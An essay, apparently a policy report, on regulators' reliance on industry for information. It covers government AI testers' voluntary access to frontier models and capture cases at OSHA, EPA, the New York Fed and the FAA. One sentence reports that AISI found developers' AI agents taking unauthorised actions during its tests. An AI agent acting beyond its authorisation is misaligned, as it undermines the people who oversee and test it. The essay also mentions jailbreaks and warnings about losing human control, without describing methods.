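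Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a regulator doing favours. Coglianese and colleagues admit that rewarding a firm for private information can look exactly like corruption. They see a trade-off between errors caused by bias and errors caused by ignorance, and suggest keeping contacts confidential for three to five years before releasing the records. Auditors could look for abuses in the meantime. Officials would still have to base any new rule on public evidence, so they would need to confirm publicly anything they had learned in private. This last safeguard is weaker when an agency does not act, because it may never have to publish its reasons for quietly dropping a rule after a private conversation.

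### What the regulator has to be able to do

Political scientists have reached similar conclusions about lobbying. In *Competitive Lobbying for a Legislator's Vote* (1992), Austen-Smith and Wright model opposed lobbies and find that the legislator makes better decisions on average with lobbying than without it, even though each group wants to win.

An example with one group shows why checking matters. Suppose a proposal is good with probability 0.4, and the legislator loses 10 from a wrong vote. With no information, the legislator always votes no and loses 4 on average. Now suppose a group that always wants a yes vote learns whether the proposal is good and makes a claim about it to the legislator. The legislator loses 1 by checking the claim, and a group caught lying loses as much as it would have gained from a yes vote. In equilibrium, the legislator checks half of the group's claims, and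 one favourable claim in ten is false. The legislator's average loss, including the loss from checking, falls to about 0.44.

The benefit shrinks as the cost of checking rises. If a check cost 4, the average loss would be about 2.7. If it cost 5 or more, the average loss would return to 4, the same as with no lobbying. A rival group could help by exposing false claims, so the legislator wouldn't have to check.

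Hall and Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than trying to persuade anyone. The lobbyists supply research, political intelligence and staff work that the legislators have no time to do. On this account, a legislator who accepts an industry's help may be pursuing the same aims as before, only more effectively. The same could be true of officials in an agency, but the help could still do harm. If officials sympathetic to an industry get free research and their sceptical colleagues don't, the agency's work will shift towards the industry even though nobody has changed their mind.

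The case for industry information is therefore strongest where a regulator can check some of what it hears and discount the rest. The receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment discounted too little. A regulator can also fail because it has nothing to check a claim against. When the FDA began investigating cigarettes in the 1990s, its laboratories spent weeks looking for signs of added nicotine and found nothing useful. David Kessler, who then led the agency, recalled that when a company answered its questions, "we had no way to challenge them". According to Coglianese and colleagues, the FDA made progress by finding former employees willing to talk and by reading patent applications in which the companies had boasted of controlling nicotine levels.

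## Voluntary access for government AI testers: the case for it and against it

Governments created AI testers to have independent evidence to check against what developers tell them, which the FDA didn't have when it questioned the tobacco companies. A tester can run a model and observe what it does. But AISI and CAISI get unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so they can check a developer's claims about those models only if the developer cooperates.

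### What the testers receive

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It was already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it now had arrangements with at least five developers. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release and do research with the developers. By then the centre had done about 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

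Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing only that version shows how well the refusals work but may reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Outsiders can look for ways around the safeguards, but if the model is kept on the developer's computers, only the developer can supply a copy without them.

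The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, presumably so that officials can draw on secret knowledge of weapons or hacking. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists. CAISI's announcement doesn't specify how long testers have with a model, which documents they receive with it, what they must keep confidential, or what happens if a developer declines.

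The American terms also depend on who is in government. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The voluntary agreements stayed in place after the change of name, but by May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

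The White House has since added a voluntary scheme to test whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a White House official had declared the framework complete and that talks on the next steps were under way. The government can invite developers to take part but can't require them to.

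AISI works on similar terms. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, it tested more than 30 models between November 2023 and October 2025, some before release and some after. The government is reluctant to discuss what access each company provides. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The government's reply in Hansard was that it does not give a running commentary on the models AISI tests.

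### The Mythos 5.1 episode

Until September 2026, AISI had benefited from its relationship with Anthropic. In April it published an evaluation of a preview version of Mythos. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In June, Anthropic said that AISI, the US government and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch to find weaknesses (Quartz, 2026).

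Washington then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of both models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Washington lifted the restrictions within weeks. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting, the British Cabinet Office still commissioned an urgent assessment in August of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

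Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. Some British officials suspected that the company was acting at the American administration's request, but nobody confirmed this. Anthropic declined to comment. It had said the week before that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne's parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express reported. If so, Anthropic had not singled AISI out. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked the newer model, having begun testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks.

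On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly, relaying the story, attributed the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York that week, telling other governments that AISI should play a leading role in AI safety.

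The reported reason for the September request was that the American administration wanted to be sure American models were secure before foreign partners received them. No report describes the request, or the earlier refusal, as punishment for anything AISI had found. Retaliation is a poor explanation for what Anthropic and OpenAI did, although the timing might raise suspicion. AISI had reported in August that the two companies' agents took unauthorised actions during its tests, but OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra only weeks later.

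Accounts differ on whether the policy was new. A senior American official told Politico that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model", but Bloomberg called it a change. The official's account looks hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of Astra, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their public release. Both accounts could be right if American testers had always gone first but had previously finished early enough for the British to test before release. The change would then be a longer wait for the British, and a long enough wait would have the same effect as a refusal because they could not look for faults before release.

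It is also unclear whether the policy explains the decision about Mythos 5.1, because Politico's report concerned the models launched three weeks later. Whitehall's suspicion about that decision is plausible, given the June order and the absence of any foreign tester, but Anthropic has never given its reasons.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report, dated 11 October, that the administration had dropped its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request hadn't covered Google. He also said he was very confident that AISI "will be able to test" the latest models, which suggests that some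 had yet to arrive. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely, so they had no confirmed losses to declare restored.

| Model | Developer | Date | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Google DeepMind | By January 2026 | Yes |
| Mythos preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | No |
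| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly not |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | AISI was testing it by 12 October |

OpenAI gave AISI access to one model and reportedly withheld two others within the same month. So even when AISI had a good working relationship with a developer, it had little basis for predicting whether it would get access to the developer's next release.

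### The American centre moves towards the White House

CAISI's new name, CAISSI, includes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, he directed the federal government in October to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre lacked a permanent leader. The Associated Press reported that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was running both.

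Reports differ on how formal the centre's new reporting line is. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, said the centre was reporting informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a story in The Information, described a more formal arrangement in which three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

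Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to keep their models from AISI. If both reports are right, the official whose office decides when foreigners may test an American model will also supervise the Americans who test it. That could make the centre more effective. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Critics feared that this closeness would politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

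The move also affects how voluntary access is in practice. CAISSI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, but developers have good reasons to agree. It belongs to the department that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and its senior staff are moving closer to a president whose goodwill the companies need. The same form of agreement gives AISI less leverage because its government has far less power over American companies.

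Government testers may also face competition. In September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to controls including internal evaluations, an outside auditor and reviews by their own boards. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights organisation, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluations or hiring outsiders. Those outsiders depend on the companies at least as much as government testers do, since a developer can limit what they see or stop using them.

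### What cooperation makes possible

Much of the public case for voluntary access comes from the governments that run the testers, and they have an obvious interest in it. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026, in an answer recorded by Hansard, that close collaboration enables information sharing to reduce risks, and that AISI's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models. CAISI says that its agreements lead to voluntary improvements in products. Neither statement includes how many of the faults were serious or how many the developers would have found anyway.

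The most obvious advantage of voluntary access is speed. AISI tested its first 30 models in under two years, without waiting for Parliament to decide which models a law should cover or what developers must provide. Developers replaced their models repeatedly in that time, and a statute written for the earliest ones might have required the wrong things. But voluntary arrangements can also be slow. ENISA spent months negotiating for access to Mythos 5 and received it nine days after Anthropic launched the model's successor.

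Cooperation may also let testers examine a model more thoroughly. A developer that wants its model's faults found can build a version without safeguards, explain how its filters work and answer questions the same day. A developer responding to a hostile demand might hand over only what the demand requires and leave the testers to work out the rest.

How much this matters depends on which models developers withhold. Suppose ten models contain ten serious faults between them, and testers find 80% of a model's faults when the developer helps but only 50% when it merely obeys an order. If developers volunteer all ten models, testers find eight faults, compared with five under compulsion. If developers withhold two models with one fault each, testers find 6.4, which is still more than five. But if the two withheld models contain four of the ten faults, testers find only 4.8. Testers can therefore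 find fewer faults through voluntary access than under a legal order, even when developers submit four models out of five.

Nobody has published such detection rates, so the example doesn't show which arrangement works better. Defenders of voluntary access need evidence that willing developers reveal much more than reluctant ones would, while critics need evidence that the models developers withhold are unusually dangerous. Mythos 5.1 gives the critics some support, since Anthropic presented it as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity and relaxed its safeguards. But Anthropic also restricted it to approved partners, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it.

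Early access also gives a developer time to repair a fault before anyone can exploit it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Within days the US government acted on its belief that someone had found a way past the safeguards. Both can be true, because a bypass can be narrower than a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic could tell customers that two governments had tested its model without finding a universal jailbreak, and a customer could easily mistake that for a guarantee that the safeguards would hold.

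Testers also learn by testing. AISI can compare one model with the next because it has run its simulated attack on each of them, and its staff can recognise an unusual result. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, and called AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". If he is right about capacity, letting only Americans test American models leaves out the better-equipped tester. British expertise would also become outdated as the models it was built on fell out of use.

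The institute's most prominent advice to date drew on this kind of cooperation. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned Burnham about AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham told MPs that the institute believed AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though it remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

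According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the letter combined three years of the institute's research with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. One figure was that each OpenAI researcher now directs, on an average day, AI work equivalent to almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. No outsider could have counted this, and the institute acknowledged that many of its statistics came from the developers' internal assessments. Its warning to the prime minister therefore rested partly on numbers it couldn't check. These numbers made the danger look greater, which doesn't suit a company seeking lenient rules, but they also made its models look productive, which helps to sell them.

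### What the developer still controls

The most basic objection is that the developer decides which models the testers see. It also decides when and for how long, which gives it a say in test design.

A test just before public release may also come too late. AISI warned in a letter, according to Inc. Russia's summary, that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments then learn about the most advanced systems long after companies have started using them. CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, so voluntary agreements can cover them when the developer is willing. But a tester may not know a model exists until the developer mentions it.

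A developer that refuses faces no penalty, and this has been a complaint almost since AISI began. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused, since developers had agreed to such testing at a summit the previous November. Naming companies is about the mildest sanction available. The government's silence in January 2026 suggests that it has not adopted even that as a general practice, and the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times.

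Ministers have sometimes been more forthcoming about success. In May 2026, in a Commons exchange on Westminster Brief, a minister praised AISI as one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. If the government announces only the access it gets, Parliament will overestimate how much the institute sees. The government has an understandable reason for discretion, because a developer it embarrasses may be slower to cooperate next time, but that risk arises because developers are free to refuse.

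Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that relies on voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A defender could answer that AISI never had the job of punishing anyone and that ministers can still act on its test results, but this answer works only for the models AISI gets to test.

The September request added an objection that earlier critics had largely overlooked: a developer's own government can withdraw access even if the developer wants to continue it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He wrote that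 any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

The October reversal is only weak evidence against the more pessimistic reading of McBride's forecast, because one decision in Washington restored the access and another could end it. His argument is also less helpful to advocates of compulsion than it may appear, because if the American government forbade a company to share a model, a British law demanding it would force the company to break one country's rules.

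Access that depends on goodwill can also become a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes. Preston Byrne, a lawyer commenting from the American side, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", meaning its regulation of online speech. There is no sign that the administration made any such demand of AISI, but a tester with no right to a model has no principled basis for objecting if someone attaches a condition to access.

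By the end of 2026 the British government was asking for more openness but had not said it would require it. Narayan (2026) told Byrne's committee in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks. It asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models. According to Inc. Russia, the institute was planning draft industry standards that would also be voluntary.

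Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, thought this too weak. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he acknowledged that developers had allowed outside evaluators some access, but said that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The American position had meanwhile hardened in one respect, with Trump's new task force saying on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Under such a rule, however, the government would learn of a failure only after it had happened.

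## Does dependence change what regulators decide? Evidence from five fields

A regulator that depends on a firm for information may still make the same decisions it would have made without that dependence. To show that dependence changed a decision, a critic has to compare it with what the regulator would otherwise have decided. Carpenter and Moss propose a three-part test, which they call the gold standard for diagnosing capture. It requires a stated public interest, a shift away from that interest, and deliberate industry action behind the shift. They think many well-known claims of capture don't meet this standard.

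In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early American regulator. Olney expected the commission to take the railways' view more and more as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only one interested lawyer's prediction. Statistics can mislead too, because every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for organised winners is almost certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss credit this point to the economist Roger Noll.

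Even a strong correlation between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes can have explanations other than capture. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, mention representation, a rational decision to give some firms' circumstances more weight, and cases in which the industry and the public want the same thing. Participants' own judgments about capture aren't conclusive either. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured when they hadn't got their way.

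Informational capture is even harder to establish, because a critic must also show that the agency's need for information caused the decision. An agency with too few inspectors will miss violations even if firms answer every question honestly. An agency with weak legal powers may know about a danger and be unable to act. And officials who hear a firm's argument, check it and agree with it have not been captured. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the missing information later turned up, because researchers can then ask whether it would have changed the decision.

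### Workplace safety: a cost estimate about four times too high

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, causes a rare liver cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) restricted workers' exposure to it in 1974. The rule, which Wagner mentioned in her reply to Tai, was predicted to cost more than $1 billion, about four times what the industry actually spent.

The comparison goes back to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress. Two congressional committees asked it to examine how OSHA predicts the effects of its rules, and it published *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) in response. A supporting case study, *OSHA's 1974 vinyl chloride standard*, compared OSHA's estimates with what happened after firms adjusted. The Cry Wolf Project (1995), a campaign site, summarises the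 main report as showing that several rules, including the vinyl chloride standard, cost far less than their opponents had predicted.

Whether the bad estimate came from the industry is less clear. Agrell and Gautier, in their case for soft capture, refer to OSHA's use of inflated industry estimates. But OSHA had its own contractor on vinyl chloride. Foster D. Snell, Inc. carried out an economic study of the proposed rule under contract and addressed it, including its *Appendices to Preliminary Report* (1974), to an OSHA official. If the $1 billion figure came from this study, OSHA did not simply copy the industry's number.

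Even after hiring a contractor, the agency may still have depended on the industry indirectly. The study's appendices describe production processes and include data on exposure inside the plants, and a contractor would normally need the companies' help to obtain this information. A reader who saw only the contractor's name on the cover would not have noticed this dependence.

Cost estimates can also be too high without anyone slanting them. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) attributes agencies' overestimates, including the one for vinyl chloride, to poor data, cautious assumptions and static analysis. A static analysis prices the equipment that exists when officials write the rule. Once the rule applies, firms have a reason to find something cheaper, which even an honest engineer could not have priced in 1974. An estimate four times too high could therefore come from a biased source or from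 an unbiased one that ignored future inventions.

OSHA's final rule was slightly weaker than its proposal but kept nearly all of the reduction it had sought. In May 1974, OSHA proposed that workers should have no detectable exposure. The final rule that October allowed an average of one part per million over an eight-hour day, with short peaks of up to five. The previous limit had been 500.

One reason may be that the law required OSHA to protect workers as far as was feasible, so a high cost mattered mainly if the industry couldn't bear it. The same error could have decided the outcome at an agency that weighs costs against benefits. Such an agency would reject a rule with $600 million in benefits if it expected the rule to cost $1 billion, but adopt it if it expected a cost of $250 million.

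By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the vinyl chloride case is weak evidence of capture. The public interest, workers' health, was clear, but policy barely shifted away from it, and there is no proof that the industry produced the faulty cost figure. The case does show that an agency can issue a strict rule even when its information about costs is badly wrong.

### Environmental rules: influence before the public can comment

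The vinyl chloride case concerned a single rule, whereas Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, followed a complete set of rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited industrial emissions of toxic air pollutants. They used the agency's indexes of the documents in each rule's file to trace who had taken part and when, and they coded the significant changes EPA made to its proposals. They argue that interest groups take part very unequally at important but obscure stages of rulemaking, and that this inequality affects what the rules require.

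In the United States, a formal comment period opens once an agency has published a proposed rule. But the agency may negotiate with interest groups while drafting the proposal and again after issuing the final rule. Wagner and colleagues point out that these dealings fall outside the law that requires agencies to keep records and give everyone equal access. An industry that helps shape the proposal has less need to object to it later.

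Scholars disagreed about how far this happens. Wagner and colleagues quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that EPA had faced as many complaints and lawsuits from environmentalists as from industry. Steven Croley wrote in 2008 that few agency decisions with significant stakes escape public attention completely. But John Chubb's study of energy policy found that almost all the participating groups were from industry. These claims can all be true, because a group may sue over a finished rule without having been involved while officials drafted it.

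A count of contacts can show that an agency heard mostly from one side, as the count of meetings on the Volcker Rule also did. But some imbalance is expected, since factory operators know what their plants emit. Evidence of influence has to come from the rules themselves, and changes to a proposal are an ambiguous measure of influence.

Suppose EPA wants a limit of 10 units and expects industry to win a concession of 5. It can propose a limit of 5 and settle on 10. A researcher who compares the proposed and final rules will record that EPA doubled the permitted pollution, although it got the limit it wanted. Now suppose industry talks EPA up from 10 to 15 before it publishes the proposal, and EPA then proposes and adopts 15. The same comparison will show no change. Wagner and colleagues consider whether EPA opens with a very strict proposal because it anticipates industry pressure, whether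 the statute leaves the agency little freedom, and whether elected politicians correct any imbalance.

The Clean Air Act sets a minimum for these rules. In large categories of industry, existing plants must do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%. EPA needs emissions data from the plants to calculate that average, so the minimum may protect less against lobbying than it appears to. If the cleanest plants are missing from the data, the agency can follow the formula exactly and still set too weak a limit.

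The air-toxics research is relevant to two mechanisms, filter failure and private access during drafting. It provides more direct evidence on the second part of Carpenter and Moss's standard than a count of meetings does, because it examines what happened to the rules. It provides less evidence about intent, since a company that sends its engineers to explain a smokestack to EPA may want a weaker rule, a more workable one, or both.

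### Who supplies the evidence on AI rules

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that industries control regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. They studied public comments on artificial intelligence submitted to American federal agencies. They collected 40 requests for comment from 10 agencies, choosing requests that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and sorted the commenters by type.

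Businesses did not stand out as Wagner's theory suggests they would. For comments of equal length, they cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

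The word "alone" matters in that conclusion because the study covers public comments, and the air-toxics research suggests that much of the influence happens elsewhere. A developer that has briefed officials in person doesn't need to make the same points again in a footnoted comment.

Holding length constant also removes part of what worried Wagner. Suppose a company files 60 pages citing 30 sources and a university files 6 pages citing 6. The university cites twice as many sources per page, but officials still have ten times as many pages to read from the company. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports and articles attached to a comment, because they wanted to know what commenters cited directly. This makes sense for their question, but a firm trying to overwhelm an agency with material might well put much of it in attachments.

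Citations are also an imperfect measure of expertise. A developer that describes how its own model failed may have no published source to cite, yet its account could be more useful to the agency than a long list of references. The account could also be false, and the agency would have trouble checking it. The study measures how commenters support their claims with outside sources, but regulators depend most on industry when no outside source exists.

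Of 13,698 comments received, the researchers set aside 10,452 attachments or comments shorter than two pages, about four-fifths of which came from individuals. After they removed mass campaigns and other material, 2,664 were left. Short comments seldom contain much evidence, so excluding them probably did little to distort the comparison between organisations, but the result describes only the substantial submissions.

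The study also does not track whether the evidence affected the final decisions. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency did not change the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court. An agency that discusses a company's submission at length may therefore be preparing to reject it.

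The findings are evidence against one route to capture, in which firms dominate the formal record with technical literature. They don't address any part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because they compare what commenters submitted, not what agencies did with it.

### Bank supervision: legal access without understanding

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and can demand their records. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a Columbia business professor and former investment banker, to study the lessons of the financial crisis with eight of its senior officers. They reported that supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following up on them.

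The report was confidential, but an official inquiry into the crisis obtained it and put it online. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the report quoted one supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". Beim said that senior officers were embarrassed by the remark and asked him to remove it, but he refused. He also found that the emphasis on consensus was harmful inside the institution. Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014) quotes him as saying that it could lead to a "whittling down of issues" and to less forceful demands on banks.

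Beim explained the role of information when he testified to a Senate subcommittee five years later (Beim 2014, *Testimony of David O. Beim*). He recalled that he was running investment banking at Bankers Trust around 1980 when the New York Fed asked him to explain swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. He spent several hours doing so, but the officials left with only an elementary understanding compared with the bankers who traded swaps all day.

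Journalists asked Beim why a regulator couldn't simply demand the information. He answered that it could, but that data are not the same as insight. A bank will hand over its transactions, but the supervisor still has to find out what strategy they serve by talking to the people who made them. Those people explain more to a supervisor they get on with, while confrontation, he said, usually produces only the facts. He believed this was partly why supervisors deferred to banks.

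Compelled access does not remove this kind of dependence. The law can punish a bank for withholding a document, but it can hardly punish the bank for giving little help in interpreting it. A supervisor who wants that help in future has a reason to be lenient, even if the bank never makes a threat.

Deference might still be the right choice. Suppose a friendly supervisor learns of ten weaknesses at a bank and gets five fixed, while a confrontational one learns of only six and also gets five fixed. The bank ends up equally safe. Deference harms the public only if weaker enforcement does more harm than the extra knowledge does good, and Beim's evidence doesn't measure either effect.

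Beim distinguished strong capture, in which a regulator gives companies benefits they want, such as high prices, from weak capture, in which it fails to enforce rules they dislike. (Carpenter and Moss use "strong" and "weak" differently, to say whether the public is still better off with the regulation.) He reported a great deal of weak capture but no evidence that the New York Fed had put the banks' interests ahead of the public's. He thought timidity was common among all bank supervisors.

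He also did not think information was the main cause. He gave more weight to the hope of a well-paid job at a bank, and his most important recommendation was a three-year ban on moving to the regulated industry. He mentioned a senior supervisor of Goldman Sachs who had left for GE Capital in 2013, and asked how the prospect of such a job could not have been at the back of the supervisor's mind. This suspicion is plausible but unproven. Supervisors also wanted to agree with their bosses, which would have made them timid about anything controversial.

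Later disputes were about whether the problem had persisted. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed hired after Beim's report and then dismissed, had secretly recorded colleagues discussing Goldman Sachs. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Regulatory Capture* (2015), Dudley denied that there had been a long list of failures under his leadership. He said that the New York Fed had carried out the vast majority of Beim's recommendations, and that it had hired more specialists, made speaking up part of examiners' annual reviews, and continued to move examiners to another institution after three to five years.

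Dudley asked senators to judge supervision by the condition of the banks, the largest of which had more than doubled their best-quality capital since 2009. But at least some of that increase came from new capital rules and stress tests, which can make banks hold more capital whatever their examiners are like.

The incidents that senators raised appear to have had different causes. Segarra's recordings included a supervisor describing a Goldman transaction with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The New York Fed had reviewed the deal, so ignorance does not explain its decision not to stop it, though critics could call that decision timid. Dudley said that the Fed's lawyers considered the deal legal, that the Spanish central bank had no objection, and that the risk to Goldman's reputation was not great enough to justify stopping it.

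Senator Jeff Merkley asked why Senate investigators, not the Fed, had uncovered the secret offshore accounts that Credit Suisse ran for American clients. Dudley replied that supervisors concentrated on whether banks were safe and had never put many resources into tax matters, which suggests that the Fed had failed to look for such accounts. The chairman, Sherrod Brown, quoted a Fed supervisor who had found it very hard to challenge a bank earning $4–5 billion a quarter, so profits can intimidate even a regulator that has all the facts it needs.

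The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, which argues for ending the Fed's regulatory role, objects that Beim treated capture as a managerial problem and put too much trust in regulators' ability to foresee crises. The second objection is a serious rival explanation, because if nobody could have recognised the danger before 2008, tougher supervisors would have missed it too, and the deference would have mattered less than it later seemed.

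Insiders' testimony is good evidence that the New York Fed deferred to banks, and fair evidence that this deference was connected to its reliance on them for information. The testimony shows weaker enforcement, which is part of the shift that Carpenter and Moss require to establish capture, but it contains little about what the banks did to cause it. Under their definition, an agency that holds back of its own accord has not been captured.

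### Aircraft certification: what Boeing did not tell the FAA

The 737 MAX case has by far the strongest evidence of a firm's intent. Boeing added new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to postpone prosecution if the company met certain conditions. In the agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need. The group had understood that MCAS worked only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. In November 2016 the two pilots learned that it could also operate at low speeds, such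 as those around take-off and landing, but they didn't tell the group. The group removed MCAS from the report it published in July 2017, and American airlines' manuals and training materials then left it out as well.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short. The House transportation committee found that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The FAA approved a short computer-based course instead.

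The theory of disclosure explains why the FAA group could not protect itself by assuming the worst. Assuming the worst works when a regulator knows that a report exists and has not arrived. But a regulator that depends on a firm for facts also depends on it to say when those facts have changed. The FAA group already had a description of MCAS that had been accurate when Boeing first gave it, so the group knew of no missing report that would have made it suspicious.

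The evidence here supports all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public interest in pilots knowing about software that can take over the controls is hard to dispute, the FAA's published report moved away from that interest, and the company admitted that its employees caused this by deception. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it knew how MCAS worked and required simulator training. This is only a rough comparison, because by then there had been two crashes and a redesign. The earlier officials might not have required as much even if they had known all the facts.

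There are reasons not to call it capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires an industry to redirect regulation consistently or repeatedly, so a single deception may be better described as fraud. According to the Justice Department's agreement, the misconduct was not pervasive and senior managers had not facilitated it. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two pilots, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too. If they were right, the failure to inform the regulator began with a failure to share information inside Boeing.

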